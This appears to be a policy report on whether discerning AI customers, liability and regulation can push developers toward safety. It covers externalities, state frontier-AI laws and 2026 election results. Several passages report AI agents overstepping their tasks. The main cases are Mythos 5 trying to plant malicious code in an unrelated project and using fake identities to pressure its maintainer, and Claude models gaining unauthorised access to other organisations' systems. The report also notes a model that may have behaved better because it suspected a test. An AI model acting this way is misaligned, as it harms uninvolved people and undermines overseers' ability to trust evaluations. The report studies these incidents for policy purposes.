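| Expected harm to the shopkeeper | $2 | $0 |
| Expected harm to others | $20 | $0 |
| Total cost to the shopkeeper | $22 | $25 |
| Total cost to everyone | $42 | $25 |

The user saves $3 a month by choosing the ordinary assistant, but everyone together loses $17. Better ratings wouldn't change her choice, because she hasn't made a mistake. The games in earlier sections don't capture this problem because they leave out people who didn't choose the product.

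She would choose the safer assistant if she valued a dollar of strangers' losses at 15 cents or more, because she would then be willing to pay $3 to spare them $20. She would also choose it if the law made the ordinary assistant's seller pay for more than $3 of the harm and the seller added that to the price.

A government could instead ban the ordinary assistant. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that rules of this kind aren't paternalistic, because they protect other people and not the buyer. This answers the complaint the shopkeeper might make, that the ban makes her pay for protection she doesn't want. Such rules also have to be mandatory, since a buyer and a seller who could both opt out would do so.

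### Harm as a side effect

Buyers sometimes protect strangers by protecting themselves. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger the driver as well as pedestrians, so the driver has a strong reason to want them fixed. The buyer's interests overlap much less with other people's when a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, because the defendants are the ones who suffer if the software is biased.

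AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can spread harm to more people who did not choose to use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an agent that places forty orders before anyone checks them. Its mistakes affect the vendor, a rival firm and possibly the safety of workers, none of whom agreed to let it act.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set several of them a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused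 the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so customers can't buy the system it tested. The incident is still relevant because the agent was trying to finish its assigned task. A customer who cared only about the result might have been pleased with such an agent, even though a stranger had to deal with the consequences.

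A careful customer would also have had difficulty finding a better supplier. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that replayed the situation with seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of them frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A buyer who tested an assistant by asking it about right and wrong would therefore learn little about how it behaves during a long task. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did better, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested.

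### Harm that the customer wants

A criminal who wants to break into a company's network will look for the model with the fewest restrictions. Published test results make this search easier, because criminals can use the same hacking scores that careful buyers use to identify risky models.

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. These are the results of its test of exploiting real software flaws:

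| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts took away about a sixth of the improvement over the previous version. Few customers have a reason to reward even cuts this small. An ordinary programmer gets a model that nearly matches Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and doesn't care much how well it attacks other people's computers. A security team that attacks its own network to find weaknesses would prefer the model without the cuts, as would a criminal, and both can download DeepSeek's model instead. A hospital that fears an attack benefits equally from the cuts whether or not it uses Kimi.

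Moonshot may have been more concerned about governments than customers. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that the previous version helped with hacking tasks without resistance. The White House had also accused the company of using banned chips. We can't tell how much either affected its decision.

Customers influence a developer through its total revenue, but a small number of buyers can do most of the harm. If 999 customers in 1,000 choose a restricted model, its developer does well, but the one who wants to attack a hospital can still use another model. If that other model is open, its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

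Askell and colleagues raise a similar problem with facial recognition, which some buyers may want to use to suppress political speech. A company may lose money on safeguards against this if it isn't liable for misuse. Microsoft, which sells the technology, asked for regulation for this reason.

### Catastrophes that nobody can learn from

People learn to avoid a bad restaurant because it makes a few customers ill at a time. A catastrophe, such as an AI system causing a national power grid to fail, may happen without smaller failures first. A developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year has a 99 percent chance of avoiding one for its first ten years. During that time, its customers would see the same clean record as those of a far safer firm.

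In this case the customers are among the possible victims, but their self-interest is too weak to help much. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, or about 12 cents for each person on earth. The developer could prevent the disaster by spending $200 million a year, which would add $10 to the annual bill of each of its 20 million subscribers. The precaution is worth five times what it costs, but a subscriber who considered only her own risk would be paying $10 to avoid an expected loss of 12 cents. Her subscription alone would also have almost no effect on what the developer did.

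The developer also has too little reason to pay. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. Askell and colleagues note that companies may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than they could pay.

### When profit leads firms to invest in safety

Askell and colleagues argue that a company interested only in profit will still invest in safety if customers, courts and regulators make it bear the cost of failures. Each of these pressures depends on certain conditions:

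| Source of pressure | Conditions | Problem with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Firms and customers know how safe the product is, customers act on it, and the harm falls on them | Safety is hard to judge, and outsiders bear much of the harm |
| Courts | Victims can trace the harm to a firm that can pay | Harm may be spread thinly or exceed what the firm owns |
| Regulators | They understand the risks and act in time | The technology is complex, and firms can move abroad |

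The harm does not fall on customers, and that alone stops the shopkeeper from buying the safer assistant, even though she and her supplier meet every other condition for customer pressure.

Even developers may not know how safe their products are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of them after searching roughly 141,000 records of its models' activity, but the search missed the fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August. A further search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Searches this thorough are good evidence, but neither customers nor the outsiders whose systems are at risk have access to the records.

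A race to launch first can weaken all three pressures. Askell and colleagues concede that this depends on launching first being an advantage, which it may not be, since companies that enter a market later often do better. They also argue that drug companies, which have similar reasons to hurry, don't neglect safety in the same way because law, industry rules and the market make them bear more of the cost of failure. The comparison supports regulation more than reliance on discerning users, because few patients can judge for themselves whether a new drug is safe.

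### How much people pay to spare strangers

The calculations so far assume that buyers care only about themselves, which is too pessimistic. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber 2013) describes a laboratory market with six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Each product was worth 50 units to its buyer. One version cost nothing to make but took 60 units from a bystander, while the other cost 10 to make and harmed nobody. If everyone had been selfish, only the harmful version would have sold.

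The harmless version took about 45 percent of sales, a share that was stable over time. Adding sellers did not reduce this share, and making buyers look up which version was harmful reduced it only slightly. Buyers paid more for the harmless version, but not enough to cover its full extra cost, so sellers paid the rest.

Buyers and sellers together had to give up 10 units to spare a bystander 60, or about 17 cents per dollar of harm prevented. The shopkeeper would need to pay a similar amount, 15 cents. If AI customers behaved the same way, nearly half might choose the safer assistant. That would be a large improvement, but more than half of the harm would remain.

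Real customers may be less generous. In *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, Rodemeier (2026) tested this with an online supermarket that offered customers carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere. The experiment had 255,000 participants, according to an earlier version of the paper. For some customers, the supermarket paid part of the offset's price, and for others it increased the amount of carbon the offset saved.

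More customers bought offsets when they were cheaper, but not when they saved more carbon. Rodemeier concludes that customers were not willing to pay anything for the carbon reduction itself. When the supermarket told them it was contributing to the cost, the amount they were willing to pay rose to €16 a tonne. In a survey, customers had said they would pay €238 a tonne.

If AI buyers resemble these shoppers, they might pay a little extra for an assistant labelled responsible, but no more if it spared strangers $20 than if it spared them 20 cents. A developer could earn the same reward with a token gesture as with serious safety work. The supermarket is probably a better guide to AI than the laboratory, because the harm an AI assistant does to strangers is usually uncertain and out of sight, while buyers in the laboratory knew exactly how much they would take from one particular person.

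People who care about outsiders may also leave the market instead of paying more. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* reports an experiment in which people showed moral concern by trading less when trade hurt third parties. Trading less prevents some harm, but a person who gives up AI altogether provides no revenue to developers that made their products safer.

#### Staff and investors

Askell and colleagues believe that companies care about more than profit. They point out that technology workers have shown concern about the effects of what they build, and that investors may share it, but they don't measure how much extra safety this concern produces. Concern inside a company could matter more than concern among customers, because engineers can see problems that customers can't, and a few engineers can delay a release.

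One company's restraint may achieve little if another takes its place. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands shows that an AI company will sometimes give up revenue over how a customer might use its product. But OpenAI took Anthropic's place, so the refusal may not have changed what the Pentagon could do.

### Making the developer pay

Liability can work even if nobody cares about strangers. If victims of the ordinary assistant could recover all $20 of the harm from its seller, the seller would have to charge about $40 a month to earn what it did before, and the shopkeeper would choose the safer one at $25. With these numbers, it would be enough for victims to recover anything above 15 percent of the harm. If they recovered only a tenth, the ordinary assistant's price would rise by $2 and the shopkeeper would still save $1 by buying it. A court could make up the difference by doubling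 the damages in successful cases.

Victims first have to find out who harmed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that liability can't work without a record linking an agent's decisions to its actions. An agent that used fake identities, as Mythos 5 did, would be hard to trace without the operator's help. Some harm may have no single source. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of AI-written falsehoods, which take people time and money to check but are difficult to trace or put a price on.

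It may matter less whether victims sue the company that built an AI model or the one that deployed it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a developer that sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. When only the agencies are liable for accidents, the developer still invests in safety because they will pay higher fees for a safer model. It may invest too little, since the fees don't reward it for the full benefit. Making the developer liable leads to a similar result. The analysis covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

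Insurance could help a firm pay for larger accidents, but it also weakens the firm's reason to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this problem is usually worse when the policy covers harm to others. Someone insured against her own injuries still doesn't want to get hurt, but a firm insured against hurting strangers has no such motive to be careful. The insurer would have to provide one, for example by charging careless developers more.

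Liability is therefore most promising for side effects that victims can trace to a firm and that the firm can afford to pay for. It is weaker against deliberate misuse, because the developer can blame the criminal, and an open model's developer may be in another country and earn nothing from the download. In the trillion-dollar example, a court could take everything the developer owned and still leave 95 percent of the damage unpaid. The developer would have to take the $200 million precaution before any harm occurred, which governments can require through measures such as licensing and audits.

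## Whether careful consumers strengthen or weaken demand for regulation

Governments are more likely to require licensing and audits if voters, companies or officials press for them. People who have learned to tell safe AI from unsafe AI might add to that pressure. Or they might decide they can look after themselves and don't need a new law.

### How discernment could lead to regulation

The shopkeeper who wouldn't pay $3 more a month for the safer assistant might still vote for a law that requires it. Suppose her ordinary assistant mostly harms other shopkeepers, and theirs cost her $20 a month. Switching on her own wouldn't reduce that loss, but a law that made everyone switch would save her the $20 and cost her $3.

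Weak pressure from customers is therefore poor evidence that people don't want regulation. ChatGPT lost few users over its developer's Pentagon contract, but many of those who stayed may have wanted the government to set limits. Voting for a rule also takes less knowledge than choosing a product, because the shopkeeper has to understand that AI assistants can harm strangers but doesn't have to know which one is safest.

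Companies may want regulation too. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one reason a firm might cut pollution further than the law requires is to bring about stricter standards that raise its rivals' costs. A careful AI developer could support safety rules for the same reason, though discerning customers can either strengthen or weaken this motive.

In the earlier example of hidden quality, a careful assistant costs $15 a month to supply and is worth $20 to a user, while a careless one costs $5 and is worth $8. The careful developer may need a law to stay in business if users can't tell the two apart, but it does well without one if they can. A user gains $3 from a careless assistant sold at cost, so the careful developer can then charge up to $17 and earn $2. A law that made its rivals equally careful at the same cost would push the price down to $15 and eliminate that profit. The developer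 would gain from the law only if compliance were harder for its rivals. For instance, if supplying a careful assistant cost them $18, the developer could charge almost that much and earn nearly $3.

AI companies are divided over regulation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of some companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign network that argues that regulation entrenches large firms and helps China. Nothing suggests that customers' preferences led to either position.

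Agencies may also enforce rules to protect their reputations. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues this about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Reputation and Power* (2010). In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. She became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency stronger powers over new drugs.

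Under conditional trust, a regulator loses revenue when users leave, but Americans could reward the FDA without giving up medicines or judging thalidomide for themselves. They only had to recognise afterwards that the agency had protected them. This takes much less discernment, but it can make an agency too cautious, since people blame it for a harmful product it approved and rarely notice a useful one it delayed. It also depends on the public learning what the agency did. Officials who test AI models under secret rules can expect little credit for finding a danger and little blame for missing one.

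### When private action makes a law seem unnecessary

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan encouraged people to save electricity. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, tested whether thinking about their own efforts would make people want less from the government. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes the surveys, which covered about 12,000 people. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken, and everyone said how much they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions.

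People who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax, whatever their political ideology. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't had it the first time, and opposition grew most among those who ticked the most boxes. He suggests that people who feel they have done enough don't want the government to make them do more. A checklist with only one very easy step had no effect. But in another survey, ticking a box to say that recycling was important reduced support by 15 percent.

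The checklist reminded people of what they had done and didn't change how much electricity they saved. The experiment therefore didn't test whether years of careful behaviour make someone less interested in laws. Werfel warned against applying the result to committed environmentalists who campaign for government action.

An easy alternative policy can also reduce support for a demanding one. In an online experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Among those who could choose only between a carbon tax of $40 a ton and doing nothing, 70 percent chose the tax. Others could also enrol households in green electricity by default, with a right to opt out. Only 55 percent of this group chose the tax, although they could choose both policies.

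Repeating the experiment with 800 people produced smaller drops in support for the tax, of about eight percentage points, which could have been due to chance. In a further experiment with 802 people, support fell more, from 45 to 26 percent. Offering default pension saving instead of default green electricity in that experiment left support for the tax unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, despite their training. Their support for the tax was 76 percent when they considered it first and 59 percent when they considered green electricity first.

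Support for the tax seems to depend on what people believe the easy policy can achieve. In the last experiment of this series, 60 percent of people supported the tax after considering green electricity, compared with 72 percent of those who had also read that green electricity would have little effect on total emissions. The second group supported green electricity just as much. All these decisions were hypothetical, and none concerned AI. Still, they suggest a simple precaution, which is to list plainly on an AI safety label the dangers it doesn't cover.

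#### Why AI may be different

Other researchers have found that personal action rarely reduces support for public policy. According to *Moderating spillover*, reflecting on one's own green behaviour can increase support for climate policy. It reduced support only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. A carbon tax on household energy meets that condition, whereas the cost of mandatory AI testing would fall first on developers. A law that visibly made AI assistants more expensive or less helpful might be more likely to lose support.

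The effect has appeared outside Japan, though. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture but was less likely to affect their support for biodiversity policy.

Checking AI may also teach people about a product's faults, whereas turning off the lights teaches them nothing about how power companies behave. Someone who checks an assistant's answers about her father's medicines may find mistakes, realise that other people would miss them, and want somebody to test the product. She might equally conclude that anyone can avoid the problem by being careful. The climate experiments can't show which reaction is more common.

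The size of the effect also matters less when support is high. If 55 percent of voters favour a law, a relative fall of 13 percent reduces support to 48 percent, which is no longer a majority. If 80 percent favour it, the same fall leaves support at about 70 percent.

### Improving just enough to prevent a law

Companies can use this effect to their advantage. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which firms' relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict government rules. Activists and officials presumably knew more about environmental policy than most voters, so knowledge of a subject may not be enough to prevent the effect.

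The effects were strongest when every company in the industry joined. That may be hard to achieve in AI, where one developer can refuse to sign a safety pledge and another can release an open model from abroad. But if all the best-known American companies signed, the pledge might still look complete to a voter who has never heard of the other developers.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) had already modelled the strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers in their model can campaign for a law, but campaigning takes resources. Firms move first, and can voluntarily improve enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. This resembles a company's attempt to keep a competitor out of its market, except that the firms succeed by making consumers better off.

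A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a law would give AI users extra safety worth V, and that winning it would cost them L in time and money. If firms voluntarily provide safety worth v, a campaign is worthwhile only when

V − v > L

If V is $100 million and L is $30 million, firms can prevent the law by providing safety worth $70 million. Users are no worse off than if they had campaigned, because campaigning would have gained them $100 million and cost them $30 million. The firms are better off if the additional safety work required by the law would have cost them anything. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* derives the conditions under which self-regulation helps some people and hurts nobody, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

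Firms provide safety here because they face the threat of a law. If users organise better and L falls to $10 million, firms have to provide $90 million worth of safety. If L is more than $100 million, they can ignore the users. As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues report that American firms cut their toxic emissions when membership of conservation groups rose, which they treat as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. Membership is an imperfect measure of that threat, because places where more people join such groups may also have employees and customers who dislike pollution.

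Discernment helps users in this bargain because they have to judge what firms are offering. Suppose the companies publish impressive safety commitments that users believe are worth $70 million but are worth only $40 million. The users don't campaign, and they end up $30 million worse off than they would have been with the law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* makes the related point that the benefits of self-regulation depend on firms making a genuine effort. Users who can spot an AI's bad answers may still fail to recognize empty commitments.

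The firms also need to satisfy only the people who might campaign. A compromise that suits AI users can therefore be bad for people who had no part in it, for example if the unfinished safety work would have protected them from cyberattacks.

#### Boycotts that aim at a law

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study the contest over time between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who may step in. In their analysis, voluntary improvement by the firm saves the cost of running a public system but also delays regulation. When there is no active regulator, the firm improves to prevent or end a boycott. When there is one, the firm improves to prevent regulation, and the activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely.

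A boycott that drives away few customers could therefore still be politically useful, for example by showing lawmakers that people care enough to give up a product. The campaign against ChatGPT is more promising in this role than as a way to deprive OpenAI of revenue. But the company may make the smallest concession that ends the boycott, and campaigners may then struggle to bring people back for the longer job of passing a law.

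### What Americans say they want

AI regulation has broad support in the United States, at least as a general idea. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but a majority of both said AI was moving too fast:

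| View of the pace of AI development | Share |
|---|---|
| Democrats who say it is too fast | 76% |
| Republicans who say it is too fast | 54% |
| All adults who say it is too fast | 64% |

About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

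People can want AI under human control without supporting any particular law, since that wish leaves open what a law would cost, how it would be enforced and who would have to comply. Many also distrust the politicians who would write the rules. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while each party was trusted by a little over a fifth.

The published results don't compare heavy users of AI with people who rarely use it, or people who know a lot about it with people who know little, so they can't show whether discernment increases demand for regulation. Even if knowledgeable users did want more regulation, that might be because people who follow politics closely also tend to learn about AI.

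### What the 2026 elections showed

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress by a wide margin. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI hadn't decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

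Surveys of voters also seem to conflict. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

Both figures can be right if the questions differed. A voter might choose a candidate mainly because of the cost of living and also count the effect of data centres on her electricity bill as a major factor. She would be in the 56 percent but not the 1 percent. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

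Voters were clearest about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities opposed data centres in their own communities. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that this anger helped Democrats win.

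This demand for regulation had little to do with choosing safe products. A family living next to a data centre has the same reason to oppose it whether it runs a careful assistant or a careless one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried that self-driving trucks would take his job, and being an excellent judge of chatbots wouldn't help him keep it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar Mills covered that voters were angry more about losing control of their lives in general than about anything specific AI had done.

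The elections therefore suggest that people can bring about regulation without being discerning users, and that public anger may not produce regulation that makes AI products safer. A limit on new data centres could slow AI development, but it wouldn't require anyone to test an assistant for dangerous medical advice.

#### Campaign money and the new Congress

According to Gage, AI-focused campaign groups spent $72.3 million, with groups friendly to the industry spending $27.9 million and groups that wanted more safety or opposed the companies' power spending $44.4 million. Two of the latter groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim.

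It is hard to say how much the money contributed to this, because some of the losing candidates would have lost anyway in such a large swing. Hashim still expects the results to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money, and thinks a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could pass in early 2027. President Trump would still have to sign it.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a major AI bill, argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). She has an obvious interest in reading the result this way. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) think AI was connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy. But they point out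 that very different kinds of Democrats won and that they agree on little about what to do.

Voters who want regulation would still need some discernment to get effective regulation. They can easily see whether Congress has passed a law, but not whether the agency responsible has the staff to enforce it. A party under pressure to act before 2028 could satisfy many of them with a law that sounds strict and changes little, much as a company can satisfy them with a voluntary pledge.

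### Whether consumers brought about federal controls

The federal government had begun to control the release of advanced AI models well before the elections. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

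Security concerns explain these controls better than consumer pressure does. Governments use export controls mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and officials keep the testing framework secret partly for security reasons. The president had also resisted calls to slow AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults in the September poll disapproved of his handling of AI, so he doesn't seem to have been following public opinion closely.

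The United States acquired something close to a licensing system while most users stayed with the assistants they already had. Public worry may have made the controls easier to introduce, and we can't rule out that officials had the coming elections in mind, but neither influence depends on customers choosing safer products.

Controls that come from security concerns may also fail to protect consumers. An official who worries about cyberattacks has little reason to test whether an assistant flatters its users or gives them the wrong dose for a drug. Security agencies may even want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Careful consumers could still influence regulation by pressing for tests of the everyday failures that security agencies ignore.

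### How to find out which effect is larger

An experiment could directly measure how discernment affects demand for AI regulation. Researchers would give a random half of the participants accurate safety ratings and let them switch assistants, then ask everyone whether they supported a law requiring testing. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent. Asking participants to donate part of their payment to a campaign would test whether they meant what they said.

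Some results would point to one effect and some to the other:

| What researchers could measure | If discernment adds to demand | If it replaces demand |
|---|---|---|
| Support for mandatory testing among people who use safety ratings | Rises | Falls |
| Lobbying by developers that win careful customers | More for binding rules | More for voluntary standards |
| New laws in states that introduce AI labels early | Arrive sooner | Arrive later |

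The last two comparisons would need care because a state that introduces labels early may already have voters who want strict laws, and a developer may lobby for rules because it expects them anyway. Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing states with similar public opinion and laws before the labels appeared.

An experiment should also vary what participants read about the ratings. Some would read that the ratings cover only harm to users, and others that every major developer has agreed to take part. Based on the climate and environmental experiments, we expect the first message to protect support for a law and the second to reduce it. Researchers should ask the same people again several months later, because a reminder that lowers support immediately may have no effect by the time people vote.

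## How regulators can rely on user choice and strengthen it

A regulator that wants help from users can try to raise the share of discerning users (s) or the accuracy of the evidence that users rely on (q). It can also try to lower the cost of checking (m), raise the penalty for unsafe developers (F), or make its own enforcement cheaper (k). Bashir and colleagues think their results support combining several of these measures. In their model, neither regulation alone nor blind trust was enough to keep the market safe.

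Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. This table draws mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
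| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Published from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Published | Published | Published, partly in machine-readable form |
| Reports of single incidents | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
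| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

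### Standard disclosures

Standard disclosures should make checking easier, because users know where to look and can compare the same information across models. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report on each new model that gives its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York requires identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so one document can serve both states.

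The woman choosing an assistant for her father's medicines could learn from these reports whether the developer intends the model for medical advice, but not how often it gets a dose wrong or whether it flatters its users, because the laws don't require developers to report either. If the company that built her assistant used another firm's model, the assistant may have no report of its own, since the reporting duties fall on the firm that trained the model.

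The reports these laws require therefore deal mainly with dangers that individual customers can do little about. That is reasonable if the main readers are governments, journalists and engineers, who can spot a weak risk assessment and tell others. But the reports mostly leave out the everyday failures that customers could avoid by choosing well.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will make the risk summaries easier to compare by requiring large developers to publish them in a machine-readable format, which a comparison website could collect automatically. But the developers still choose their own tests. If one hires a hundred experts to attack its model and another hires ten, their results could mean quite different things. Developers in all three states may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

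The EU's AI Act requires simpler disclosures for ordinary users. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and users of AI tools must disclose deepfakes. Companies that make AI generators must also mark the output so that other software can recognise it as AI-generated. A 2026 amendment gave the makers of generators already on the market extra time to add these marks, and postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Anyone can understand a notice that a reply came from AI, but the experiments on flattery found that knowing this doesn't protect people from being influenced by the reply.

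### Registers that link models to their tests

A test result is useful only if the buyer knows which product it covers. Alalawi and colleagues call model registration essential because users can't judge regulators without knowing which evaluations belong to which systems. A good register would give each version of a model an identifier, list the products that run on it, and link to its evaluations, with their dates and results. Cursor's customers could have used such a register to find out that they were relying on a model from Moonshot.

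The main benefit of a register that flags outdated ratings would be more accurate information. Suppose published ratings are right 90 percent of the time for the versions that evaluators tested, but 40 percent of products have since moved to a new version, for which the old rating is right only half the time. Overall accuracy is then 74 percent. If safety costs an eighth of revenue, the share of users who must follow the ratings to make safety worth its cost to developers rises from 16 to 26 percent. With the register, users could ignore outdated ratings or ask for new ones.

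According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), New York's new AI office must publish a list of large developers that have registered. The list won't help users tell careful developers from careless ones, since both have to register. The EU's planned public database of high-risk AI systems is closer to what users need, although it may not include general-purpose assistants.

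Developers update their assistants often, so a register can fail if nobody maintains it. An outdated entry could mislead people more than no entry at all. A register also needs a sensible rule for when a change to an assistant counts as a new model. If every adjustment counted, evaluations would soon be out of date, but if few did, a developer could change an assistant's behaviour considerably and keep its old rating.

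### Incident reports and enforcement records

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, but each state will produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names.

Suppose there are five large developers and the summary lists three serious incidents without naming the developers responsible. A user learns that advanced AI sometimes goes wrong, but not which developer to avoid. The summary could even hurt the most careful firm, because users may suspect it along with the others.

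Confidentiality can encourage reporting, because the developer first decides whether an event meets the legal definition and may interpret that definition more narrowly if it expects press coverage. It also lets regulators receive details that would help criminals if published. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing financial-regulation platform to share the confidential reports securely. That could make enforcement cheaper, since several states could learn from one report, but it wouldn't inform users. As a compromise, regulators could publish the developer's name and a short description of the event after the developer has fixed the problem.

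The definition of an incident also leaves out most near misses. Before passing California's law, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a stranger's software project, but this would probably not qualify as an incident because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

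#### Judging the regulator's work

Conditional trust requires a public record of the regulator's work, including how long developers took to fix the problems it found. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators also register their planned tests in advance and explain any later changes. If an evaluator announces ten tests and publishes six results, anyone can ask about the other four. An evaluator could still plan ten easy tests, so experts would have to review the plan.

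New York is building the capacity to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced an AI unit in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state is also setting up a research center that will test models rather than rely on companies' claims (Shanklin, *New York will independently test AI models*, 2026). The center will examine issues that matter to ordinary users, including privacy and manipulation (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). If it publishes its results by product, users could learn more from them than from the reports the law requires from developers.

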